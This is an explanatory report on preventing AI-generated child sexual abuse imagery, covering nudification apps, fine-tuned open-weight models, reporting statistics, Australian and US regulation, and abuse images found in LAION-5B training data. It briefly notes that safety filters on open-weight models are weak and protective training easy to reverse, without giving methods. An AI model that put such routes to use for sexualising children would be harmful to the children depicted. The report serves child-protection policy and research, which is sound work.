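# Safety by design for generative image tools: building in child protection and removing features

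## How image generators are used to sexualise children, and what safety by design means

A generative image tool can create a picture from a typed description, or alter an uploaded photograph as the user describes, within seconds. Some people use these tools to produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM), a term that covers material either made or altered with generative AI. Some of the children shown do not exist, but the material is often based on images of real children, such as a classmate's picture on social media, a family snapshot, or images of abuse that already circulate online.

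The law has mostly dealt with such images after they are made, by criminalising them and requiring platforms to remove them. Safety by design is the principle that a provider should foresee and reduce harm while building a product. For an image generator, that could mean cleaner training data, tests before release, checks on what users upload, or leaving out a feature. Which of these measures can work depends largely on how the tools generate images.

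### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them on a very large collection of captioned images, usually taken from the web with little cleaning. The training software adds a measured amount of random noise, like television static, to an image and gives the noisy image and its caption to the model. The model estimates which part of its input is noise. The software compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its next estimate is slightly more accurate. After many millions of rounds, at every level of noise, the model can recover a plausible picture from a very noisy one, guided by the caption.

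To generate an image, the software starts with only noise, subtracts part of what the model estimates the noise to be, and repeats this, often a few dozen times, while the user's text guides each step. The result combines patterns from many training pictures and is rarely a copy of any one of them. Abuse images in the training data are therefore a danger, but removing them does not eliminate the risk, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Some newer generators build an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, and they too depend on captioned pictures.

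In image editing, the model takes an uploaded photograph and an instruction, and regenerates some or all of the photograph. It keeps whatever the instruction doesn't change, such as the face, the pose or the room. This is useful for removing a stranger from a holiday picture, but dangerous when the photograph shows a child, because a sexualised edit can keep a real child's face.

### The model and the product around it

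An image app is a product built on a model. A capability is what the model can produce, whatever the product allows, while a feature is a function the product offers its users, such as editing an uploaded photograph. A company can switch off photo editing overnight without changing the model's ability to edit. But most schoolchildren cannot use that ability until a product offers it through a feature such as an upload button.

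How much a provider can control depends on how it releases the model. A closed model runs on the provider's own computers, and people reach it only through the provider's service, so the provider can inspect and refuse requests and change the model later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the American child-protection charity Thorn, points out that nobody can moderate content on private copies of such models, that their safety filters are vulnerable, and that users can easily reverse protective training.

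### Three routes to the same harm

The simplest form of misuse is typing a request into a hosted service. The result depends on what the model can draw and what the provider blocks. Large general-purpose services prohibit such requests, but others invite them. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that finds abuse imagery and has it taken down, came across companion sites with simulated child characters that could also generate criminal images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that members of the public had found these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

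A second route is nudification, which starts with a photograph of a real child. It means using AI to alter a picture of a clothed, identifiable person so that they appear naked or sexualised. It takes no skill, and the person doing it is often another child. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that only 2 per cent of the young people surveyed admitted to having made such images, and that most of those had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. IWF analysts have since seen nudifying apps add sexual video features.

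The third route takes more effort and gives a provider the fewest ways to intervene. Offenders download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case abuse images, to change what it produces. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, found that offenders who make new images of known victims mainly use models that have spread freely across the internet. The routes also overlap. Many nudification apps are adapted open-weight models with a simple interface, so a fourteen-year-old using one on a phone may not know that it relies on the third route.

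### Who is harmed, and how

An altered photograph harms the child in it even though the picture is fake. Classmates often make these images, which can spread through a school in a day. Children who ring the British helpline Childline about them are often frightened and ashamed, according to Rani Govender of the charity NSPCC. In Thorn's survey, 62 per cent of young people expected that they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34 per cent of actual victims had done so.

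Survivors of earlier abuse suffer differently, because offenders use existing images of them to make new ones. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription sites that let customers generate pictures from a choice of models of children, some clearly copies of known victims. A girl police rescued years ago can appear in new images of abuse that never took place.

Synthetic images also make investigators' most urgent task, finding children who are in danger now, harder by adding to the material they must search. Kale and colleagues write that when an offender alters a genuine abuse image, police may be unable to tell whether it shows current abuse, a survivor who is already safe, or a fabrication. Some offenders now exploit such doubt by claiming that authentic recordings of their crimes are AI output, which IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) calls the deepfake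 defence.

Image generators are also used for sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to spread intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. Offenders used to need a picture the child had sent, but the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has seen cases in which the child refused and the offender generated one. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 13 per cent of American victims said the perpetrator had used AI to create the blackmail material, and an Australian survey of young people that put the share at 41 per cent. The Australian question covered any digital manipulation, which probably explains much of the difference.

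Sexualised images of identifiable children harm those children directly. When no real child is recognisable, the argument that the material is harmful rests on indirect effects. Thorn and the IWF both argue that it makes child abuse seem normal and raises the risk that viewers go on to commit it. The research Thorn relies on shows a link between engaging with this material and contact offending, but not that one causes the other.

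### What the figures count

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation on their services. It received 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These figures don't measure the number of generated images, though many people read them as showing a huge rise in such images. Kale and colleagues, for example, describe the more than 440,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as reports of AI-generated material.

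Most of those reports did not concern AI-generated images. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, from January 2026, discusses a somewhat higher total for the same half-year, 485,000, which the New York Times had published. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. Bloomberg had just established that all of Amazon's reports came from scanning its own AI training data against hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image, and that it had set the matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage were false alarms. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which could mean a generated picture, an attempt to generate one, or an old picture in a training set.

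NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the whole of 2025:

| Reports | What they concern |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Submissions by Amazon AI Services, with no information that police could act on |
| over 145,000 | Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report |
| over 133,000 | Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what kind |
| over 30,000 | Users trying to generate AI-CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt |
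| over 12,000 | Abuse material that other companies found in training data |
| over 7,000 | Users generating or possessing AI-CSAM |
| over 3,000 | Other uses, such as exploitation through chat |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes 182,000 reports to offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-CSAM, which is the sum of the rows on users who applied AI to an abuse file, tried to generate AI-CSAM, or generated or possessed it. That is about an eighth of the headline number, but it is still a lot, and it is hard to reconcile with Pfefferkorn's further conclusion, drawn before the breakdown came out, that reports of AI-CSAM are "very low-volume". About 175,000 of the 182,000 involve a file that a user supplied, which suggests that uploads deserve at least as much attention as prompts. These figures need some caution, because software recognises a known abuse file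 far more easily than a new image, so companies will report more of what they can match. The figures also leave out models running on private computers, which nobody reports.

NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted material flagged just over 11,000. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims, many of them abused in this way by someone in their lives.

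The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have viewed and judged criminal under British law. In 2025 it counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated ones, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos the year before. The 4,586 still images made up 1 per cent of all the abuse images the IWF acted on that year, and 97 per cent of the AI images showed girls. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 more AI images, nearly 40 per cent more than the stills from all of 2025, as bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). These totals depend partly on where analysts choose to search, as the IWF acknowledges, and one child may appear in many pictures. The totals show that the material is spreading, but they do not measure how much exists.

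Report Remove, a service of the IWF and Childline, helps British under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). These figures are based on the children's own belief that the images were fake, and they include ordinary photo editing.

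Surveys produce much larger numbers. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 1 in 17 American teenagers, or 6 per cent, said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them; the survey's full sample was 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) draws on household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries and estimates that at least 1.2 million had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Self-reports can err in both directions. Stigma may keep children from disclosing, as Thorn warns of its annual survey in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), and some children may report a fake that they suspect exists but have never seen. Still, an estimate of over a million children does not contradict a count of thousands of assessed files, because a nudified picture that passes between phones in one school will probably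 never reach a hotline.

### Safety by design

Safety by design is older than software. In 1956, after children had suffocated inside old refrigerators whose latches opened only from the outside, the US Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, which required manufacturers to build doors that a child could open from inside. Engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard if possible, put a guard around it if not, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. Terms of use that forbid sexual images of children are a form of warning.

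Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applied the idea to digital services in 2018, when it began an initiative called Safety by Design. In 2023 it extended the approach to generative AI. The measures in its *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* include adversarial testing before release, age-appropriate design and third-party audits. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant warned that relying only on regulation after the event could mean "a huge game of whack-a-troll". Thorn's 2024 principles apply the same approach to the development, deployment and maintenance of a model.

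The refrigerator comparison is imperfect because no one was trying to defeat the new door, whereas offenders work together to get round safeguards, and anyone who downloads a published model can rebuild it. People also disagree, mostly without saying so, about how much safety by design requires. A careful company can meet a standard of "reduce harm". Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants companies to build tools "which cannot be abused this way", but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a general-purpose image model.

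A legal requirement could take hold at any of these points:

- training data: what developers collect, and what they take out before training begins;
- the model: changes to the trained parameters that weaken or remove a capability;
- testing: what a developer must check before release, when producing the forbidden image would itself be a crime;
- the product: checks on prompts, uploads and outputs, default settings, and channels for reporting;
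- the feature: whether to offer a function such as editing photographs of real people, and to whom;
- the market: whether anyone may supply a tool whose design serves this purpose;
- distribution: the sites that host models, and the app stores, search engines and advertisements that lead people to the tools.

A provider that trains its own model and runs it as a closed service can build in protections at every stage, from the training data to the product's features, and can keep doing so after release. The developer of an open-weight model has most of its influence before publication, when it chooses the data, trains the model and tests it. Sellers of nudification apps have no wish to add protections, so pressure has to come from laws on supplying such tools and from the app stores and search engines where teenagers find them.

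## How content rules in industry codes differ from design requirements

Most laws that now apply to image generators are content rules, which require companies to detect, remove or restrict certain categories of material. A design requirement covers what a tool can do and how its provider built it, so it can apply before anyone has made a harmful image.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 imposes a simple content rule on online platforms. Someone who finds an intimate image of themselves posted online without their consent can send the platform a signed request. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The rule covers realistic AI fakes as well as photographs. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images. But by the time a victim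 can send a request, somebody has already made and posted the image, and probably shown it to people the victim knows. The removal duty also doesn't apply to a company that only supplies the editing tool and hosts nothing that users post.

Australia also sorts its legal rules by type of material, but its regulator has written several design duties into them.

### Classes, codes and standards

The Online Safety Act 2021 borrows its categories from Australia's classification scheme for films, publications and games. Class 1 is material so extreme that classifiers would ban its sale. Class 2 is mostly pornography and other material for adults only. The codes divide class 1 into three groups. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B covers drug-related material and less extreme crime and violence, and class 1C covers certain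 kinds of pornography.

"Child sexual exploitation material" is a wider category than AI-CSAM. It includes exploitative or offensive depictions of a person who "is, appears to be or is described as a child". The category therefore covers invented children and does not require proof of a real person's age.

Industry associations draft a code for each part of the online industry. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) registers a draft if it gives the community adequate safeguards, and the code then binds every company in that part of the industry. If a draft falls short, eSafety can write a binding standard itself (eSafety, *Explanatory Statement*, 2024). It did so in 2024 for messaging and similar services, and for designated internet services, a broad category of websites and apps that includes most stand-alone image generators. In 2023, eSafety sent back the industry's code for search engines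 because the draft did not cover the generative AI that Google and Microsoft had begun adding to search.

Nine further codes, the last of which took effect in March 2026, cover class 1C and class 2 material. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* explains that they aim to keep children away from pornography, including deepfakes. These codes protect children as viewers, so a pornographic image generator could check every user's age and still nudify an uploaded photograph of a child, which falls under the class 1A rules.

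### What the standard requires of an image generator

The class 1A rules for these tools are in eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. Its strictest AI duties fall on "high impact generative AI" services, which let users produce material with machine-learning models and could generate pornography or material that would be refused classification. A service can meet this definition even if no one has used it to make an illegal image. eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) lists as examples pornography generators and some nudification apps that lack effective controls to stop people using them on children.

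A service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk of such output "immaterial", so a provider can avoid the heavier duties by making the tool safe. Because the definition applies to the product as a whole, two services that use the same model with a dangerous capability may be classified differently if only one is well guarded.

A provider in the category must, at a minimum:

- prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation material;
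- regularly review and test its models for the risk that people will use them to generate it;
- promptly adjust the models and add safeguards after a review or test;
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it;
- make the model's output distinguishable from other material, for example with embedded marks of origin;
- warn users who look for abuse images, and point users whose prompts contain terms associated with such material to services for reporting or support.

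The standard's duties to prevent, test and adjust are design duties, although its title names two classes of content. Before making a material change to a service, the provider must also assess which features and settings could minimise the risk, choose the most appropriate and effective ones, and keep them in the service. It must tell eSafety when it decides to add or remove a feature, unless it reasonably believes that the change won't significantly increase the risk of high impact material. Because the provider makes that judgement itself, it may not tell eSafety about a new editing tool if it underestimates the danger.

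eSafety can demand to see the latest assessment of features. Up to once a year it can also demand a compliance report, due within two months, which sets out the provider's safeguards with supporting evidence, the volume of exploitation material it found, and how it found it. The report must include any aspect of the service's design that limits the provider's ability to find such material.

Many of the duties call for "appropriate" action, which depends partly on the level of risk and the service's scale and reach. The duty to prevent abuse outputs has no such qualifier, but it includes a note about providers that lack visibility into or control over their models and must rely on other measures. One example is a small company that builds an app on another firm's model.

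The firm that supplies the model may have far fewer duties. eSafety classes a service that provides pre-trained models for businesses to build into their own products as an "enterprise" service, in the lowest risk tier. Such a service has to do little more than keep records, assess risky changes, notify eSafety of them and produce documents on request. The heaviest duties therefore fall on the company that runs the app, even when only the supplier can retrain the model.

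Sites where people upload and download models have their own category, "model distribution platform". A host's terms of use must require uploaders to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their models will generate child sexual exploitation material. The host must also have systems that deter and disrupt misuse. If it learns that someone has used a hosted model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. eSafety can ask how many models the host found in breach and what it did about them.

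None of these provisions expressly requires a host to test a model before publishing it, so their effect depends largely on what the host happens to find out. Another note in the standard keeps a host outside the high impact AI category even if visitors can run models and generate prohibited material on its site. Such a host is not subject to the minimum duties to test models and prevent abuse outputs, though the general duty to deter and disrupt still applies. This exclusion is hard to justify because, for users, the site works much like any other image generator.

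### What safety-by-design documents ask

eSafety's 2023 position statement on generative AI starts earlier, with the development of the model. It applies the three principles of eSafety's Safety by Design initiative: the provider's responsibility for safety, users' control over their own experience, and transparency. It is advice, and no company faces a fine for ignoring it.

The framework that Thorn and All Tech Is Human published in April 2024 is also voluntary but far more detailed. Seven companies helped write it, and ten committed to its principles at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI, the visual-effects company Metaphysic and a site where users share image models. Hugging Face, a leading host of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework but was not among the ten.

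Under the framework, a company developing a model should choose its training data carefully, remove and report any abuse material, and repeatedly test what the model can produce, because offenders will run those tests if the developer does not. It should also add marks of origin that are hard to remove. When deploying the model, the company should check users' inputs and the model's outputs, assess models before hosting them, and publish an account of its child-safety measures with each model. During maintenance, it should cut off access to tools built or adapted for abuse and update safeguards as misuse changes.

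Thorn's framework goes well beyond the Australian standard on training data. The standard requires providers to detect child sexual abuse material in that data. Thorn also wants developers to address the presence of ordinary pictures of children alongside adult pornography, since a model can combine the two into abuse images. A duty to remove illegal material doesn't cover this risk, because both sets of pictures can be lawful.

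The framework also extends responsibility to search engines, social platforms and companies that host datasets. It leaves out app stores, domain registrars and suppliers of computing power. Thorn acknowledges this omission and says it chose to concentrate on the companies with the most influence early on.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual progress update, reports that companies voluntarily filtered several training datasets, blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, and removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. They also sent hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC, though that figure includes material unrelated to AI.

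The companies' safeguards still had gaps. Some companies had cleaned training data with general pornography filters, which can miss signals specific to child abuse material. More companies needed ways to stop models from combining innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. Almost no openly released model carried reliable marks of origin. Model hosts did not consistently check uploads, and search engines did not consistently remove nudification tools from their results. Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people from using AI coding tools to build new nudification apps.

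The figures in Thorn's update are too weak to support its conclusion that safety by design is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The companies supplied the figures, Thorn did not verify them, and the update gives totals without failure rates. A service that blocked 200,000 attempts may have let through 200 or 200,000 more. The update does show that companies could carry out many of these measures within about eighteen months.

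Thorn has also been trying to formalize the framework. In September 2025, a working group it led at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, voted to send a draft recommended practice to ballot. The practice would still be voluntary, but a regulator could cite it as a benchmark.

### The two kinds of duty compared

In their pure forms, the two kinds of duty differ on most of the points that matter to a company or a regulator:

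| | Content rule | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone reports or detects material in a prohibited category | The tool creates a foreseeable risk of misuse |
| Timing | Once the material exists | Before release, and before each significant change |
| Who carries the duty | The service where the material appears | Whoever can change the tool, including the model's developer |
| What counts as compliance | Prompt removal, or a working detection system | Adequate tests, and safeguards that deal with what the tests found |
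| Evidence a regulator can demand | Removal times, complaints, numbers of files | Risk assessments, test results, reasons for design decisions |
| Lawful but harmful output | Outside the rule unless legislators widen the category | Within reach, but safeguards may block harmless pictures too |

eSafety's standard combines them. It applies to a service because of what the service can generate, and requires testing, but it measures success by whether the output falls into a prohibited class.

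The difference in evidence matters because removal counts are hard to interpret. If a service removes twice as many abuse images this year as last, its detection may have improved or its image generator may have become more dangerous, and a regulator cannot tell which from the number alone. Test results are easier to interpret, provided the regulator knows what the company tested and how often the safeguards failed. Without those details, a design requirement can produce only assessments that nobody uses.

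Content rules are harder to apply to output that may be lawful. A picture of a real girl in her school uniform, altered to show her in a bikini and a suggestive pose, may or may not meet a legal definition of exploitation material, but she will feel humiliated either way. A content rule requires someone to decide whether each picture meets the definition, usually after it has spread. A provider that refuses to alter the clothing or pose of real children avoids that decision, but also refuses some edits that nobody would object to.

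### One button under both approaches

A hypothetical company runs a photo-sharing app and plans to add an "Edit" button. Users will be able to upload a photograph, type what they want changed, and post or download the result.

Under a rule that only requires companies to remove images on request, a company can launch a button that sexualises uploaded photos. Suppose a boy uses it on a classmate's holiday picture on Friday and posts the result. The classmate hears about it on Monday and asks for the image to be removed, and the app deletes it on Tuesday. The company has complied in full, but the button still works. If the boy had instead sent the image privately to six friends, she might never have learned which company to ask.

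A stricter content rule could require the company to scan for abuse material. Matching against hashes of known images would not help, because the holiday picture was innocent and the altered one did not exist until the boy made it. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, might recognise the altered picture and block it. Whether it does so reliably enough depends on its design, so the content rule is already becoming a design requirement.

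Under a full design requirement, the company's work starts before launch. It has to consider who will appear in the uploaded photographs, often children on a family app, and what a malicious user might ask for. It could limit the button to backgrounds and lighting, refuse changes to clothing and bodies, or exclude pictures of people. It tests the safeguards with lawful substitutes for the prohibited images, records the results, and delays the launch if the safeguards fail. A regulator can ask for those records on launch day, before anyone has complained.

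This has drawbacks that the removal rule avoids. The app may refuse when a mother asks it to put her son in a pirate costume for a birthday invitation. The work may delay the launch by months, even though nearly all users would have used the function harmlessly. The company will also misjudge some people's ages, and some adults who look young will be unable to edit pictures of themselves.

### Which rules apply to X

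In Australia, the invented button's place in a photo-sharing app would affect which rules apply. eSafety's standard does not apply to a service when another code or standard also covers it and better fits the service's "predominant purpose". An image generator on its own website could face the standard's explicit duties to test and adjust its model, but the same generator inside a social network might not, because the service's main purpose is still social networking.

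Correspondence released under freedom-of-information law shows that eSafety began investigating X (formerly Twitter) in October 2025 over child sexual exploitation material on the service and X's compliance with an industry standard (eSafety, 2026). X sought judicial review, arguing that a different industry code should apply to it. The case was still running in January 2026.

The correspondence also shows why X might care about the answer. X was removing the material that eSafety reported, but eSafety kept finding more, which users advertised through common hashtags. eSafety wrote that it had not found such material so readily on any other mainstream service. It questioned whether X was detecting, disrupting and deterring the material and taking steps to minimise its future distribution, as the standard requires. The case is contested, but if eSafety's account is accurate, X could comply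 with a rule that required only removal while users continued to distribute the material.

In the same month, eSafety wrote to X about Grok, the AI system that users were prompting on X to sexualise photographs of real people. In replies to members of the public, eSafety said that X and Grok both had duties under Australia's "industry codes and standards", but did not specify which ones.

When rules are sorted by service type, the same image generation function can carry different duties depending on the product that contains it, and a company can contest the classification before anyone examines its safeguards. Sorting rules this way made sense when search engines, messaging apps and photo editors were separate products, but companies now add image generation to all of them. A duty could instead attach to the function, for example to any service that lets people alter photographs of real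 people. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as altering, but moving the tool into another app would no longer change whether the duty applies.

### The case for content rules

Content rules give companies more certainty than design requirements do. Legislators define the prohibited category, courts interpret it, and a company can train its staff on past decisions. A regulator can check whether a platform met a 48-hour deadline without deciding how photo editors should work. This leaves developers free to experiment and spares small companies months of testing for risks that may never arise. Content rules also arguably restrict free expression less, because a removal rule applies to a particular image, whereas a restriction built into a tool also stops people from making lawful pictures, and usually no one is told what the tool would have refused.

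The categories in content rules are not always clear. In Australia, the boundary can depend on whether a depiction is "offensive" or likely to offend a reasonable adult. If the person depicted is invented, even their age is a matter of impression. A platform that fears a fine will often delete images it is unsure about, so content rules also suppress lawful images. They interfere less with products than design requirements do, but they leave the victim to discover the image and ask for its removal, by which time her classmates may have seen it.

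The more serious objection to design requirements is that they may reward paperwork, because a company can write a careful risk assessment and release the tool unchanged. The remedy is to require results as well as procedures. eSafety's standard does this by requiring providers to prevent abuse outputs, but it sets no failure rate or common test for judging whether they have succeeded.

Content rules work well for known abuse images because a hash identifies copies with little effort wherever they appear. But nudification starts with a harmless photograph, and the most useful time to intervene is before the tool has produced an image to remove. This is a reason to keep the content rules and add design requirements for the tools.

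### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia has just voted to replace much of this system. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* reports that a government review found rules focused on removing material, together with industry codes and standards, "no longer sufficient". The review recommended a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Parliament passed a law creating such a duty on 25 November 2026, So (2026) reported in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. The law supersedes the industry codes, and breaches can cost a company A$109 million or up to 5 per cent of its global revenue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

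The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft from September, shows how the duty was meant to work, though Parliament passed an amended version. The draft requires those responsible for an online service to ensure a "safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. People in Australia must be protected from seriously harmful material, including anything that depicts child sexual abuse. The draft expressly covers services that let users generate material with AI and share it through other online services, which removes some of the uncertainty about how image generators are classified.

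Providers would have to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks at least once a year, and again before any change that could create new ones. Each assessment would have to identify the content and design features that cause a risk, and record how effective the provider expects its safeguards to be, and why. eSafety could obtain an assessment within 30 days, prescribe benchmarks for it, and direct a company to take specific action. The provider of the invented photo app would have to assess the Edit button in writing before launch, whatever kind of service the app was.

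The duty is a hybrid of content rules and design requirements because it still defines much of the harm by categories of material. The Department of Infrastructure's list of design features includes recommendation systems, endless feeds and other devices that keep people on a service, but not photo editing. However, the list is not exhaustive, and a risk assessment must also cover a service's other "systems or processes", so a provider could hardly ignore an editing tool.

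The draft also gives eSafety a separate power over nudification services. If eSafety has reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website is predominantly designed or used to generate fake nudes, it can order app stores and search engines to remove the app, links to it or advertisements for it, normally within 24 hours. A general-purpose image generator would fall outside this power even if thousands of its users made such pictures, as long as most of its use was for something else. According to So, the law as passed lets eSafety remove "nudify" apps and content.

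The main objections concern the breadth of the duty. According to ABC News' *Australia set to pass digital duty of care law* (2026), the US ambassador warned that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and heavy penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and the conservative opposition objected that ministers and eSafety would decide what was harmful. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) instead found the September draft's definition of safety narrow, arguing that it concentrates on harmful content and conduct and would probably not cover risks to elections or freedom of expression.

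The complaint about vagueness has some merit for categories such as material that "encourages or promotes hostile attitudes towards women", which the draft listed as harmful to children. It is much weaker for sexual images of children, which are already illegal. A narrow requirement to test whether a photo editor can produce these images, and to fix the editor if it can, would not need a broad definition of harm.

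To win the Greens' votes, the government added a right for individuals to sue. ABC News and So describe it as a right to sue social media companies, while Information Age reports that it also covers harm from AI services. This difference could determine whether a girl can claim damages from the company that supplied the tool someone used to nudify her photograph.

The September draft would bring the power over nudification apps into force the day after royal assent but delay the duty of care and the repeal of the old codes and standards for twelve months. If the final law keeps that timetable, the existing standard will continue to apply to image generators in Australia until late 2027.

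## Keeping the capability out of the model

Removing an editing feature leaves the underlying model unchanged. A more ambitious form of safety by design would keep the capability out of the model, so that even a cleverly worded prompt could not elicit it. Developers can try to do this before training by filtering the data so that the model never learns to depict certain things. After training, they can try concept erasure, which alters the model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept.

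### Matching training images against known abuse material

The most basic filter looks for abuse images that somebody has already identified. Hotlines such as NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep lists of hashes of these images. A developer computes the hash of every picture it has collected and discards any whose hash is on a list. Nobody has to look at the pictures, and the hotline doesn't have to hand over the originals, which most companies could not lawfully possess.

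A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file, so resizing a picture even slightly changes its hash completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises how the picture looks, so a cropped or compressed copy has a similar hash to the original. The developer must decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more pictures unrelated to abuse.

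Amazon's loose threshold, which produced most of NCMEC's AI-related reports in 2025, made sense for filtering training data. Amazon removed the matches before training, and a collection of billions of pictures can spare some harmless ones. But the threshold worked badly for reporting crime. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's investigation, reports that nearly all the matches were in data from outside sources and that Amazon could not say where the pictures had come from. Without that information, NCMEC could not trace the images or have them taken down. A design requirement could separate filtering from reporting, with developers discarding every loose match, reporting the credible ones, and recording each picture's web address when they collect it.

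Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also told Bloomberg that they scan their training data. Google and OpenAI had found suspected abuse images and reported them, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. NCMEC told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent very few AI-related reports but included details that police could use. Hash matching is therefore feasible at the scale of the largest developers, and a regulator could reasonably expect them to do it.

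Hash lists cannot identify an abuse image that no hotline has seen. A classifier might, because it analyzes what a picture shows. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, or technical description, for a classifier of child sexual abuse images. But developers also have to train classifiers on images, which can include abuse material. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* describes one such case, NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers used to build a nudity detector. The Canadian Centre discovered that over 120 of the pictures showed abuse victims who were already known or had been identified. Over 250 academic works had used or cited the collection.

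### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known case of contaminated training data is LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion captioned pictures on the web. The German non-profit LAION published it so that researchers outside the large companies could study and train image models. It holds links and captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight models.

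In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the index contained links to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined perceptual and cryptographic hashes with classifiers and a search for pictures that closely resembled known ones. The last two methods turned up new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. According to 404 Media, Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances in total, and the outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the pictures came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so avoiding a list of notorious websites would not have kept them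 out.

LAION had tried to filter out such material before publishing the index. It withdrew the index at once, and in August 2024 released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. To clean it, LAION compared the index with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, and with further hashes from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It did not need to open any links, because it had stored a hash of every picture in 2023 for an unrelated security project. It removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably dead already.

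LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says the figure refutes claims that the index contained many thousands of such links. The bound applies only to material that its partners knew about by July 2024. LAION also matched only exact files, so it could have missed a resized copy of a known image. The results also depended heavily on which list was used. The Canadian Centre's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, while the IWF's 2.2 million produced only 18. A developer that checked only the IWF's list could have truthfully said it had screened its data while leaving nearly all the known material in place.

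LAION concluded that automatic filters were not reliable enough without hash lists from expert organisations. It also complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from the press only a day before publication, which left it little time to act before the public knew the links were there.

Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. By then people had copied those models onto their own computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

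### Concept fusion

Before Thiel's report, people who worked against child abuse thought the models had this capability because they combined what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Thiel's discovery added a second explanation without disproving the first. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, Thorn gives both as reasons why one early open-weight model was unusually dangerous.

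It's hard to say how much the abuse images in the training data contributed to this capability. The suspected abuse images made up fewer than one in a million of the pictures in LAION-5B, although some victims appeared in many of them, which makes it easier for a model to learn a particular child's face. Researchers can't lawfully measure the effect by training one model with the abuse images and another without them.

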